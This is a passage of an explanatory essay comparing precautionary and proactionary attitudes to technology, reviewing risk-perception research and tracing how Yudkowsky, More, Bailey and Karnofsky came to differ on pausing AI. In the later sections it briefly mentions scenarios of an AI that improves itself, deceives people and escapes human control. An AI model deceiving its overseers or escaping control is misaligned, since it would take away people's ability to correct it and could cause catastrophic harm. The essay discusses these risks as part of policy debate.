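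This depends on the trial causing only a tenth of the harm. If the smallest trial can cause the whole loss of 12, its expected value falls to about 0.1, which is worse than acting at full scale. More's self-copying machine would be such a case, because a single escaped copy might cause the whole loss. Superintelligence might be another. Less capable AI can be tested without that danger, but people disagree about how much those tests reveal about a system that outperforms everyone.

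Option value passes the swap test because it favours whichever choice is easier to reverse. Governments have also used this reasoning to delay regulation, leaving activities unregulated while they waited. Sunstein quotes US guidance from 2003 that told agencies to consider putting off a decision while they gathered better data, and warned that delay has costs too. A pause in AI also closes off an option if it might become permanent, as wolajacy fears. In the example with perfect study, waiting is still better unless the chance of never resuming is above 75%. If the research were less successful, a much smaller chance would favour acting now.

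A default can also affect how much people learn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Alessandra Arcuri's argument that companies have a reason to gather information when they must show that their product is safe. If the law treats a product as safe until someone proves otherwise, they may avoid finding out whether it is. Max More would reply that a company cannot study a product it is not allowed to try. The rules for drugs meet both concerns by allowing limited trials and making the company pay for them.

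### Rules with conditions

Both principles can be stated as conditional rules that pass the three tests. A precautionary rule would hold a technology back if it could realistically cause ruin, if restraint would make ruin less likely overall, if the loss of benefits from waiting is acceptable, and if people can learn about the danger while they wait. A proactionary rule would allow a technology if its worst harm is limited, if people can notice the harm and stop it, and if they learn more by using the technology than by studying it.

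The two rules are compatible. A person can apply the proactionary one to heart drugs and the precautionary one to self-copying machines, much as Yudkowsky did in 2005. Most of their conditions are factual, such as whether a harm would spread, whether other countries would join a halt and what researchers could learn during one. Whether a lost benefit is acceptable is a moral question, and treating it as a matter of who bears the burden of proof does not answer it.

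Neither rule covers a technology that might cause ruin and that people can understand only by building it. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is such a technology has to compare the two errors directly and say how much more weight they give one than the other.

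## Whether caution about technology is a stable trait: claims and tests, 1982 to 2017

How people weigh the two errors could be a stable trait, or it could change from one technology to the next. If it is stable, many advocates of halting AI would also disagree with accelerationists about pesticides and nuclear reactors. Several writers have claimed that people fall into lasting types according to their attitudes to risk, and psychologists have tested related claims with questionnaires, experiments and gambling tasks.

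### Cultural outlooks and political camps

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people select which dangers to worry about in ways that help them defend the kind of society they favour. Later researchers worked with four outlooks, which Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris list as hierarchy, egalitarianism, individualism and fatalism. On this theory, egalitarians should worry most about dangers that big industry creates, such as nuclear waste, because they object to inequality and concentrated power. Individualists value free markets, so they should worry more about regulation, while hierarchists should worry about crime and disrespect for authority. Fatalists think they can do little about any danger.

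The theory does not imply that people are cautious or bold in general, or even about technology as a whole. An individualist who is relaxed about a reactor may be alarmed by a new regulator, and an egalitarian who resists nuclear power might welcome solar panels.

In a 2012 column, Project Syndicate's *The Future of Ideological Conflict*, the sociologist Steve Fuller suggested that the division between precautionary and proactionary attitudes could replace the one between left and right. Fuller explains in an interview, the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part One*, that traditionalists from the right would join communitarians from the left in a precautionary camp, the "down-wingers". Libertarians from the right would join technocrats from the left, who want experts and the state to direct progress, in a proactionary camp, the "up-wingers". Fuller developed the idea with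 the lawyer Veronika Lipińska in a book, *The Proactionary Imperative* (Fuller and Lipińska, 2014).

David and Meredith, in *Review of Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska The Proactionary Imperative*, doubt that this division is new. They point out that technocrats and romantics already disagreed within the early British socialist movement, and that Whigs and Tories had similar differences on the right in the 19th century. Fuller admits that writing a manifesto for the up-wingers would be much easier than winning an election with it.

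### A state that promotes risk-taking

Fuller keeps More's default but wants a different kind of government to apply it. More's principle protects individual innovators from people who want to restrict them. In *Towards a Proactionary Welfare State* (2014), Fuller wants the state itself to promote risk-taking. It would spread the entrepreneur's attitude throughout the population, monitor experiments and publicise their results, and compensate anyone the experiments harm. Fuller thinks the welfare state has wrongly come to mean protection from threats, and partly blames John Rawls, whose theory of justice asks people to guard against ending up badly off.

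Fuller does not object in principle to state coercion, provided that the government proposes a positive goal by which people can judge it. *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, the second half of the Breakthrough Institute interview, gives precedents including the New Deal and the American policy of busing children to schools outside their neighbourhoods to mix classes and races. Fuller and Lipińska also reject the view, common among transhumanists, that markets make questions of distribution unnecessary. According to David and Meredith, Fuller and Lipińska want a left that offers everyone an equal "right to enhance" instead of protection.

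Fuller accepts coercion for a good purpose, so he cannot follow More in rejecting restrictions just because they force people. He relies instead on More's argument from learning, and holds that experiments, simulations and clinical trials can never replace what people learn by using a technology in the real world. He would allow precaution only as an exception, with the burden of proof on whoever wants to apply it in a particular case.

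Compensation partly answers the complaint that innovators impose risks on others, but it comes after the harm, and the victims may never have agreed to the risk. Scalambrino (2014), in *Steve Fuller, Veronika Lipinska*, quotes the bioethicist Carl Elliott's objection that "the real issue is who exactly is expected to take those risks". Elliott cites the Tuskegee experiment, in which American researchers left Black men's syphilis untreated. Compensation is also impossible if nobody survives to receive it. Fuller compares humanity to a seasoned gambler who keeps raising the stakes but "loses affordably", which cannot happen when the loss is ruinous.

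It is also unclear what unites each of Fuller's two camps, because Fuller describes the difference between them in several ways. In the Breakthrough interview, the camps differ in their optimism about people's ability to manage risk, which is a belief. In an email debate, *Exchange on Holbrook and Briggle's "Knowing and Acting"* (Briggle, Fuller and colleagues, 2013), Fuller says that precautionary people see humans as part of nature and proactionary people want to leave nature behind, which is a difference in values. Fuller also asks whether a person sees uncertainty as a threat or an opportunity, and whether they presume that fracking is bad or good until the other side makes its case. Only this last description is directly about a default. A person could doubt that engineers manage risks well, want humanity to settle in space, and still have no fixed view on which side should have to prove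 its case.

### Holbrook and Briggle's reply

The philosophers J. Britt Holbrook and Adam Briggle think that a government cannot work out what to do from either the precautionary or the proactionary principle. In *Knowing and acting* (2013), they warn that people can use either one to disguise decisions they have already made. Their main example is fracking, the pumping of fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. An environmentalist who fears polluted water and a venture capitalist who fears a poor return on investment can each claim to be guarding against the worst outcome, although the first wants to stop the drilling and the second wants it to continue.

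They add that the principle people support can change with the technology. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, is precautionary about fracking but proactionary about solar and wind power. A libertarian may call for precaution if fracking would spoil their enjoyment of their own land.

Someone who weighs errors the same way for every technology can still reach different verdicts, so these examples don't show that people lack a temperament. A person who restricts any technology with more than a 10% chance of serious harm will restrict fracking and allow solar panels if they put the chance at 20% for fracking and 1% for solar panels.

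Holbrook and Briggle place the two principles on a continuum according to how much people should know before they act. A caricature of proaction that ignores every risk is at one end, and a caricature of precaution that stops all innovation is at the other. Actual supporters of either principle fall in between, since Max More wants some assessment before action and the European Commission doesn't demand certainty. Holbrook and Briggle would drop the phrase "burden of proof" and have supporters and opponents discuss the "burden of risk" in each case: who must pay for the studies, who will bear which harms, and who will repair the damage.

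Those questions are useful, and More's clause doesn't answer them, but people still need a rule while they discuss them. In *Knowledge kills action*, a later version of the paper, Holbrook and Briggle describe how Texas and Pennsylvania let fracking go ahead and dealt with problems as they arose, while New York imposed a moratorium during its impact studies. Both approaches allow research and discussion, but only the first let companies drill while the studies continued. Lipińska similarly argues in the email debate that after scientists have assessed a risk, a policymaker still has to press "the green or the red button".

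In that debate, Briggle accepts that it makes sense to call a person "a proactionary" and objects only to the idea that a formula can turn this outlook into policy. This position allows for a proactionary temperament, but surveys and experiments are needed to show whether anyone has one.

### Cultural outlook and perceived danger

In 1990 Karl Dake, a doctoral student at Berkeley, turned the cultural theory into a questionnaire. People said how far they agreed with statements that expressed each outlook and how much various problems worried them. Dake and Wildavsky reported promising results from an American sample. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* (1998) that Dake had left out several hazards that showed no significant correlation with the outlooks. Dake had also asked only how concerned people were, not how large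 they thought the risks were.

In later, mainly European studies, Sjöberg found that the outlooks explained only about 5% of the variance in perceived risk. Variance measures how much people's answers differ from one another. If ratings of a hazard on a scale from 0 to 100 typically lie about 20 points from the average, predictions based on people's outlooks would still typically be wrong by about 19.5 points. Correcting for imprecise questionnaires raised the figure only from 5% to 7%. In a representative sample of 1,022 people in France, Brenot and colleagues found that the outlooks explained at most 6% of the variance for any of 20 risks.

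Sjöberg also tried Dake's original American questions on 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California, and many of the links with concerns reappeared. Worry about the dangers of technology had a correlation of 0.36 with egalitarianism and −0.16 with individualism. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship and −1 is a perfect opposite.) Worry about a foreign attack on the United States had a correlation of −0.15 with egalitarianism and 0.36 with individualism. So the individualists in Fresno worried about different things, as Douglas and Wildavsky had predicted, and were not less anxious in general.

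These answers don't fit Fuller's forecast well. Across 36 concerns, individualism and hierarchy had almost the same pattern of correlations, with a match of 0.96. Fuller expects libertarians and traditionalists to split, but their nearest equivalents in Fresno worried about the same problems. The pattern for egalitarianism matched the one for support of liberal policies at 0.94, which looks much like the old division between left and right. This is a small and unusual sample from the 1990s, though, and Fuller was predicting a change that had barely begun.

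Sjöberg's *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) proposed a different explanation of perceived risk, based on a person's attitude to the technology, their general sensitivity to risk and a specific fear. This model explained well over 30–40% of the variance. It predicts better partly because its variables are closer to perceived risk itself. Someone who dislikes nuclear power and fears radiation will naturally rate a reactor as dangerous, but the model does not explain the dislike. Sjöberg acknowledges that cultural theory appeals because its questions are much more distinct from perceived risk.

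For this dispute, the most interesting part of the model is sensitivity to risk. In the Fresno study, Sjöberg measured it as a person's average rating of every hazard except the one being predicted. If that average helps to predict the remaining rating, some people see more danger than others in almost everything. They resemble the pessimist of the first section, who supports many restrictions because of belief rather than temperament. Some of the effect may also come from people who tend to give high ratings on any scale.

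According to the Times Higher Education article *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*, newness is "hardly the most important factor" in perceived risk, and people oppose nuclear waste sites mostly because they find the hazard unnatural. Someone who dislikes the unnatural may accept a new technology that seems natural to them.

### The nanotechnology experiment

Cultural theory is hard to test on established hazards, because people have already heard a great deal about them from other sources. The legal scholar Dan Kahan and several colleagues, including Slovic, instead chose nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, which most Americans then knew little about. They observed in *Affect, Values, and Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* that members of the public readily judge whether nanotechnology's risks outweigh its benefits despite knowing almost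 nothing about it.

Polls had shown that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it better, so many commentators expected support to grow as the public learned about it. *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009) tested this on about 1,850 people, some of whom received no information while others read a balanced account of possible risks and benefits. Reading the account didn't make people more favourable overall. Readers with individualistic and hierarchical values were more likely than similar people in the uninformed group to think the benefits outweighed the risks, while readers with egalitarian and communitarian values were less likely to. The link in the earlier polls was misleading because people who already favoured technology were also more likely to have learned about nanotechnology.

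The experiment shows how people with different values can come to hold different beliefs after reading the same evidence. Suppose two readers initially put the chance of serious harm at 8%, and both would allow the technology only if that chance were below 10%. After reading the same text, one lowers the estimate to 5% and the other raises it to 20%. They now disagree about whether to allow the technology, although neither has changed how they weigh the errors. An observer who saw only their verdicts might wrongly attribute the disagreement to temperament.

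Letting values shape beliefs about a technology need not be irrational. A reader with good reasons to distrust companies may treat a company's assurance as evidence of a problem, while another reader believes it. But if values shape beliefs this way for each new technology, the result will look much like a stable preference for one default.

Sjöberg's figures and this experiment are compatible. An outlook can influence which way people's views move when they first read about an unfamiliar technology, yet explain little of the overall variation in their ratings of familiar ones. In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Kahan answers the critics by arguing that researchers should judge the approach by whether it explains differences in perceived risk, regardless of how closely it follows Douglas and Wildavsky. By that standard the nanotechnology result supports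 the approach, but the experiment covered only one technology, so it did not follow the same people from one technology to another.

### Personal risk-taking

Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz published a questionnaire in 2002 that asked American students how likely they were to take risks in their own lives. It covered financial, health, recreational, ethical and social risks, and treated investing and gambling separately. The students were not consistently bold or cautious across these areas. For example, a student might be willing to go rock climbing but not to bet a day's wages on a horse.

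Weber and colleagues also asked the students how risky each activity seemed and how much benefit they expected from it. This let them separate how much risk a person saw from how that person felt about taking it, which is close to the distinction between belief and temperament. The differences between domains mostly reflected how risky and beneficial the students thought the activities were. So the climber may dislike danger as much as anyone else, but see less of it on a rock face or enjoy the climb more.

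That result suggests being careful about inferring an attitude from a choice, but it relied on students' reports about themselves. In a much broader comparison, *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* (Frey, Pedroni and colleagues, 2017), 1,507 healthy adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin were given 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two came from questionnaires about people's own tendencies, including the one by Weber and colleagues. Eight recorded how often people did risky things such as smoking, drinking and gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, most with real money at stake. In one, participants pump up a virtual balloon, earning more with each pump but losing the money if it bursts.

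Frey and colleagues looked for a general factor of risk preference, a single score that captures what many measures have in common, and found one. Intelligence researchers use the same method, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The full model explained 31% of the variance in the measures, and the general factor accounted for 61% of that, or about 19% of the total. More specific factors accounted for the rest of the explained variance, including separate tendencies for health, financial, recreational, traffic and workplace risks. People therefore have both a general inclination and particular ones, so the 2002 finding was right but incomplete.

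When 109 participants repeated the measures six months later, their two scores on the general factor had a correlation of 0.85. This is strong evidence that the factor is stable over half a year, but it does not establish whether a person keeps the same preference from youth to old age. The factor was only weakly linked to broader personality traits. More open and extraverted people scored somewhat higher, and more conscientious and agreeable people somewhat lower.

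But the factor hardly appeared in the behavioural tasks. The average correlation between questionnaires and tasks was only 0.06, so a person's answers to a typical questionnaire barely predict how far they will pump the balloon. The tasks had an average correlation of only 0.08 with one another, and their results were less stable over time than those of the questionnaires. Correcting for measurement error did not remove the discrepancy between questionnaires and tasks.

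| Type of measure | Average correlation with others of its type | Average correlation after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| Reports of risky activities | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 |

Frey and colleagues suggest that each task may call for its own strategy, or that the sums of money were too small to reveal real preferences. They think the questionnaires are more trustworthy because people answer them by remembering what they have done. The general factor also extended to reports of real activities such as smoking, which supports their view. Even so, whether risk preference appears to be a stable trait depends on how researchers measure it.

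### What these results imply about defaults

Psychologists in these studies measured either how willing people are to take risks themselves or how dangerous they think something is. Temperament differs from both because it concerns who must prove that something is safe.

| What a researcher could measure | An example of a question | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take personal risks | Would you go white-water rafting when the river is high? | How a person treats their own safety or money |
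| Perceived danger | How large is the risk from nuclear power, from 0 to 100? | Mainly beliefs about the probability and size of harm |
| Preference about who must prove safety | If studies cannot settle whether a pesticide is safe, may a company sell it? | A preference for one default, if beliefs about the pesticide are the same |

None of the 39 measures used in Basel and Berlin assessed views on how a society should treat a new technology. A person who goes rafting accepts danger to themselves for their own enjoyment, but allowing a pesticide exposes other people to it. A keen motorcyclist can demand long drug trials without contradiction, and a cautious saver can resent regulators who delay a new medicine. The general factor therefore does not show that people who take personal risks will favour a proactionary default.

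The general factor makes such a temperament more plausible. A lasting preference about technology policy would be surprising if people had no lasting preferences about risk in any part of life, but Frey and colleagues found that some risk preferences last and extend across several parts of life. It is still an open question whether a preference about defaults is one of them, and how strong it is.

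Ratings of danger are closer to the subject, but they don't reveal the error weight, so two people who give the same rating can still disagree about allowing the technology. People may also call a technology dangerous because they already want to stop it. Sjöberg found that a person's attitude helps to explain their rating, which could mean that attitudes influence ratings or that ratings influence attitudes. The weak effect of cultural outlook on perceived risk is no evidence that temperament is weak, because someone may have a firm preference for caution that never shows in their ratings.

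A direct test would keep people's beliefs about benefits and risks as similar as possible. Researchers could describe an invented pesticide, medicine and battery, each with the same possible benefit and harm, and say that the chance of harm is somewhere between 2% and 30%. They would then ask whether companies should be allowed to sell each product while studies continue, and ask the same people again a year later. To separate a preference for restricting technology from a dislike of change, they could tell half the participants that the restriction is the new policy. Because people may not believe the stated figures, the researchers would also need to ask each person to estimate the danger and compare only people with similar estimates.

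## How transhumanists came to opposite views on AI, 2000 to 2023

The transhumanists of the 1990s shared a strong liking for new technology, but by 2023 two of them held opposite views on AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted all development of powerful AI shut down, while Max More opposed even a six-month pause. Their disagreement is rough evidence that people's views on AI depend on their beliefs and not just their temperament.

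### Yudkowsky's case for speed

Yudkowsky described how he changed his mind in a series of blog posts in 2008, listed on the LessWrong Wiki page *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*. *Raised in Technophilia* says he grew up on the side of scientists and engineers. At nine he read a book in which the science fiction writer Jerry Pournelle answered predictions of mass famine and attacked people who wanted to regulate nuclear power out of existence. In 1996 he came across the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI smarter than humans keeps making itself smarter, and decided to spend his life bringing one about. For the next four years, according to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, his plan was to "get a superintelligence, any superintelligence, as fast as possible".

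Speed seemed safe to him because he expected a superintelligence to be good. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he recalls thinking that superintelligence would necessarily bring "supermorality". *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the argument he built on this in 1997:

1. Either life has a meaning or it has none.
2. If it has none, no choice is better than any other, so this possibility cannot affect what people should do.
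3. If it has one, the question is probably too hard for humans, who need a superintelligence to answer it.
4. Anyone who objects that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity is saying either that this would be right or that nothing is right. Neither is a reason not to build it.

If a superintelligence would do nothing wrong, as this argument assumes, the probability of harm in the first section's threshold rule is zero. Anyone who believes this will allow the technology, however they weigh the two errors. Yudkowsky's enthusiasm in 1997 is therefore weak evidence of how he weighed them.

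Yudkowsky warns that he does not trust his memory of these ideas, but some of his messages from the time survive. In December 1998 Nick Bostrom argued on the Extropians' mailing list that very intelligent humans can be wicked, so superintelligences might be too, and that their builders should take as many precautions as they had time for. Yudkowsky (1998) called designing superintelligences to place a high value on human survival "exactly the wrong answer". He feared that programmers would define "human" badly and trap people in endless misery, and he thought it would be immoral to make sure superintelligences were kind to humans.

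In the message, Yudkowsky was less confident about supermorality than the later essays suggest. He wrote that he hoped and prayed an AI's reasoning would converge on the correct moral answers, and that he had no idea where it would end up otherwise. He was much surer that delay would make things worse. When Bostrom allowed that sooner might usually be better, Yudkowsky replied that delay always did harm and that circumstances could change only how much. By then his case for speed rested partly on a belief that holding back would not prevent the coming change, which he compared to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could stop, though people might get run over trying to slow it down.

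### What changed in 2002

For several years Yudkowsky kept his plan to build superintelligence while his reasons for it changed. In 1997 or 1998 he heard other enthusiasts say that defending against nanotechnology would be easy, for example with walls of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond does not withstand a nuclear weapon, and noticed for the first time that a technology might end all intelligent life that began on Earth. He concluded that people had to build superintelligence before nanotechnology. Around 2000 he began to work on giving AI a morality and set out a design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. But he treated this work as a contingency plan, went on arguing that governments could not control the technology, and still wanted his institute to start writing code as soon as it had the money.

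When someone keeps reaching the same conclusion for new reasons, it is natural to suspect that temperament plays a part. Yudkowsky partly blames his childhood technophilia and an instinct to defend plans that one has argued for in public.

In late 2002, according to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Eliezer Yudkowsky realized that his 1997 proposals, so far as they were coherent, would have destroyed the world. He had known that individual people could die and had always worn a seat belt, but he had felt that the future itself was indestructible. He decided that only one rule could have saved him: "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe." This rule is a strong precautionary default that puts the whole burden of proof on the builder.

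Yudkowsky says that his "childhood technophilia finally broke", but his views changed much less on other technologies than on AI. In *Raised in Technophilia*, written six years after the break, he still held that regulation kills many people silently. He cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. He also wrote that technophiles were "more or less correct" about the harm done by government regulation, though he had become more sympathetic to what their opponents said about technophilia.

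In a later interview, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky what he would do as king of the world. Yudkowsky said he would like an unemployed person to be able to drive someone to work for five dollars without a business licence or a safety certificate.

He also continued to support altering human beings. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* quotes a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky wanted research organisations to pursue human intelligence enhancement and complained of legal obstacles at the US Food and Drug Administration. He still had "some hope" for enhancement in a debate in January 2026, according to Stellar Moments' online summary of the recording, *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026). He would be unlikely to support enhancing the human brain if he had become cautious about technology in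 general.

The threshold rule can explain the break without any change in error weight. Even a permissive person will restrict a technology that has a tiny probability of causing ruin. So someone who stops believing that superintelligence must be moral, and sees that it could cause extinction, will demand something close to proof of safety.

This does not fully describe what Yudkowsky reports. He had accepted before 2002 that AI might go wrong, and had even argued that the risk was worth taking, but he says he had no feeling that the disaster could really happen. The rule does not account for the fact that a person can state a probability for years without acting on it.

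Another lasting trait might explain both Yudkowsky's enthusiasm and his alarm. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. Someone prone to extreme estimates could put the danger near 0% in one decade and near 100% in a later one. This habit would be unrelated to preferring one default. The critic later wrote that the post's overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky should be defended more explicitly or removed.

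### From building carefully to not building

In 2008 Yudkowsky still wanted to build a superintelligence. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a beneficial one that would set up a world with better rules, fade into the background and disappear once nobody needed it. Critics objected that such a careful builder would finish too late. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, argued in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful system, so Yudkowsky's group would probably not be first. Yudkowsky answered that researchers had to ignore their rivals to see what the problem required.

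In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI developer Ben Goertzel accepted that advanced AI might threaten human existence but rejected the institute's much stronger view. He could find no clear logical argument for that view and had to construct one himself, in which an AI without a provably friendly design would probably improve itself very fast and escape control. Legg and Goertzel both liked technology as much as Yudkowsky did, but they disputed his forecasts.

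By March 2023 Yudkowsky no longer wanted anyone to go ahead. When an open letter asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months, he wrote in TIME that the pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. He argued that a laboratory might cross a critical threshold without noticing. The rest of his case, as Cannon (2023) summarises it in *AI Apocalypse*, was that nobody had a plan for surviving superhuman AI and that making one might take decades.

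The methods that companies used had made Yudkowsky more pessimistic. He had hoped for AI that its designers would understand, but developers instead train large neural networks that even they cannot fully explain. In the 2026 debate he said that almost any "black box" superintelligence would end badly, and that watching people handle such systems had lowered his hopes for other designs as well. So the second change, from building carefully to not building, also followed a change in his beliefs, this time about engineering and the people doing it.

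### Those who kept the default

More answered the pause letter in an article called "Against AI Doomerism, For AI Progress". According to Cannon, he called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and gave several reasons:

- People have predicted global disasters for centuries and have been wrong, so such claims need strong evidence.
- China and Russia would probably not comply and might use the pause to catch up.
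- Computer hardware would keep improving during the pause, so AI might then advance in a sudden and more dangerous jump.
- A pause would slow medical research and the extension of human life.
- Many AIs with conflicting goals would probably compete, so no single one would take over.

More also appealed to comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. This gives a powerful AI a reason to trade with humans, unless it can take what they have.

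Of Max More's reasons for opposing a halt to AI, only the demand for strong evidence is about the burden of proof. The others are forecasts about rivals, hardware, medicine and the behaviour of AI. He also wanted some restraint. He opposed connecting powerful AI to potentially dangerous systems, preferred special-purpose AI to general AI and asked companies for reasonable transparency.

Ronald Bailey, who had spoken alongside More at the 2004 summit, made a similar argument in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) begins with three failed predictions. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. In 1970 the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, S. Dillon Ripley, expected three-quarters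 of animal species to vanish before 2000.

Ehrlich's and Ripley's errors are fair evidence that experts exaggerate, because people would have been there to see those forecasts come true. Russell's case is weaker evidence, partly because nobody could have lived to record that he was right. He also gave survival a 25% chance, so someone who had given it 99% would have assigned the actual outcome only about four times as much probability.

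Bailey's other argument is about learning from mistakes. Under the letter's proposal, developers would build powerful systems only when they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Bailey calls this a demand for "nearly perfect foresight", which overstates it, since drug regulators also require confidence and get it from trials. He has a stronger case when he praises OpenAI's plan to release weaker systems first and learn from their mistakes. The plan works if developers can learn from those mistakes how stronger systems will fail. Yudkowsky denies that they can learn enough this way, so he and Bailey can disagree about a pause even if they weigh the two errors in the same way.

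Cannon, who writes about Mormon theology and transhumanism, generally agrees with Yudkowsky about the risk but rejects a moratorium because he thinks secretive developers would carry on. He would rather see power become more decentralised.

### More and Wood on counting the danger

More developed his position in "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity", and the futurist David Wood replied on 23 June 2023 in *The rise of AI*. Wood (2023) objects that More leaves only two choices: stopping AI out of fear or rushing towards its benefits. He compares the situation to a dangerous river in front of a fertile valley, where travellers can look for a safer crossing or build a bridge before they go on.

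Wood's main objection is to More's arithmetic. Quoting the writer Rohit Krishnan, More had listed eight conditions for a catastrophe. The AI must have real intelligence, act as an agent, be able to affect the world, be uncontrollable, be unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people. If all eight must hold, the probability of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities. At 50% each, and if they are independent, it is

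0.5⁸ ≈ 0.4%.

(The probabilities here are invented.) But the conditions are probably linked. An AI that can improve itself and deceive people is also harder to control. Suppose the first condition has a probability of 50% and each later one has a probability of 90% given those before it. The product is then

0.5 × 0.9⁷ ≈ 24%,

about 60 times as large. Multiplying is still correct in this case, but only with probabilities that take account of the earlier conditions.

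Wood argues that people should instead add the probabilities of the different ways AI might cause a catastrophe. Someone might hack or misconfigure it, its design might be flawed, it might meet conditions its makers did not expect, or it might interact badly with other AIs. If five such routes each have a 3% probability, the total is at most 15%, and about 14% if the routes are independent.

Multiplying gives the probability of one route to catastrophe that needs several things to go wrong, while adding combines the probabilities of different routes. Wood's own routes need some multiplication, since he expects catastrophe to come from adverse developments in two or more areas together. More's list covers only one route. An AI that shares its users' values but follows a terrorist's orders would not meet the condition of alien morality, yet it could still help to kill a great many people.

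Wood also disputes More's description of regulation as a ban on anything not yet proved safe. He would let people learn from their mistakes where a failure would cause only local harm. Where a failure could cause ruin, he wants developers and governments to investigate the possible failures beforehand. Taleb and colleagues drew a similar distinction.

More replied in a comment three days later. He denied that he wanted AI as fast as possible without safeguards, and pointed out that his essay had proposed measures that would slow it down. He would hold the creators and users of AI accountable through liability law, product recalls, contracts and insurance. He wrote that the proactionary principle "definitely begins with a presumption favoring freedom to innovate" but still allows people to be cautious.

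More gave way on the arithmetic. He said that multiplying had made him uneasy, so in the essay he had listed obstacles to disaster instead. He thought this still suited the specific AI doom scenario he was addressing, but agreed that adding "makes a lot of sense" for the full range of AI risks. Someone defending a fixed preference regardless of the arguments would not have conceded that, because adding raises the estimate of total danger.

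More conceded nothing on regulators. He thinks a central agency for AI would almost always regulate in harmful ways, as he believes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has, because officials follow their own incentives and industries capture the agencies that oversee them. This is a reason to distrust the agency that Wood's approach might need, but it doesn't address the distinction between harm and ruin. Liability, the remedy More prefers, also works worst in cases of ruin.

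More's later writing supports speed with more reservations than his reply to the pause letter did. In June 2025 he began a series of posts on the singularity, the point at which superintelligence would transform the world. The first was called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity". A reader's comment quotes him asking whether people can keep technological change accelerating and still avoid an intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky had once devoted his life to causing.

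### Making an exception of AI

Like Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky admires technology but wants to hold AI back. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote that he had "a strong default" of welcoming advances in science and technology and of thinking that people worry about them too much. He called AI "a big exception" because it might change the world with unprecedented speed. His only other notable exception was biology that could help people make advanced weapons.

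Karnofsky put the risk of a world run by AI with the wrong aims at between 10% and 90% if developers soon built sufficiently advanced AI using roughly their existing methods. If everyone shared his views, he would want a global pause on general improvements to AI's capabilities, the most relevant new hardware and important new algorithms. Developers could resume only in steps that carried a negligible risk of catastrophe.

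He was much less sure about a partial pause. Like More, he feared that progress might jump when the pause ended. For the time being he favoured company policies that commit developers to pausing under stated conditions, and he hoped people with lower estimates of the risk would also accept these policies.

Someone with a permissive temperament can still reach this verdict. Suppose a person with λ = 1/9 thinks that losing control of the world to AI would be 100 times as bad as AI's benefits would be good. Their threshold for restricting AI is about 8%, so they would restrict it even at the bottom of Karnofsky's range.

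Karnofsky also says that he did not want such a pause a few years earlier. He changed his mind because researchers could by then learn a great deal from existing systems, and because a modest increase in scale might produce a dangerous one. His default view of technology in general stayed the same. His personal ties could bias him in either direction. He disclosed that he is married to the president of Anthropic and, through her, has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A commenter asked whether this had led him to prefer company policies to an immediate pause.

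The default Karnofsky describes is partly a belief. Anyone who thinks that worries about technology tend to be overblown expects p to be low before looking at a particular case. Bailey starts from the same expectation and cites the failed prophecies to support it. They disagree about whether AI belongs with the technologies that people worried about needlessly. Bailey considers it the latest in a long series, while Karnofsky thinks its speed and reach set it apart.

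| Person | Technology in general | A halt to AI | Main reason about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Thinks slow drug approval costs more lives than it saves | Wants a complete shutdown | Expects black-box superintelligence to kill everyone |
| Karnofsky | Expects progress to be good, except in biology useful for weapons | Would want a global pause if others shared his views | Thinks the world isn't ready for such rapid change |
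| Cannon | Hopes to see technology transform humanity | Opposes a moratorium | Thinks secret development would continue |
| More | Presumes in favour of innovation | Opposes a moratorium | Wants strong evidence of disaster and distrusts regulators |
| Bailey | Trusts trial and error | Opposes a pause | Thinks people cannot foresee apocalypses |

### Belief or temperament?

Temperament alone doesn't easily explain the views of the first two people in the table. Both like technology and distrust most alarms about it, yet they would hold AI back. Yudkowsky defended superintelligence in public years before he warned against it, which suggests that he, at least, isn't exaggerating his enthusiasm to make his warnings more persuasive.

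Temperament could explain why More and Bailey defended life extension in 2004 and AI in 2023 with many of the same arguments about trial and error, regulation and unproven threats. But someone with λ = 1 who thinks nearly all alarms are false would also do this. More's concession to Wood and his interest in avoiding an intelligence explosion suggest that he responds to arguments about the danger, so his consistency may come from his general expectations as much as from any preference.

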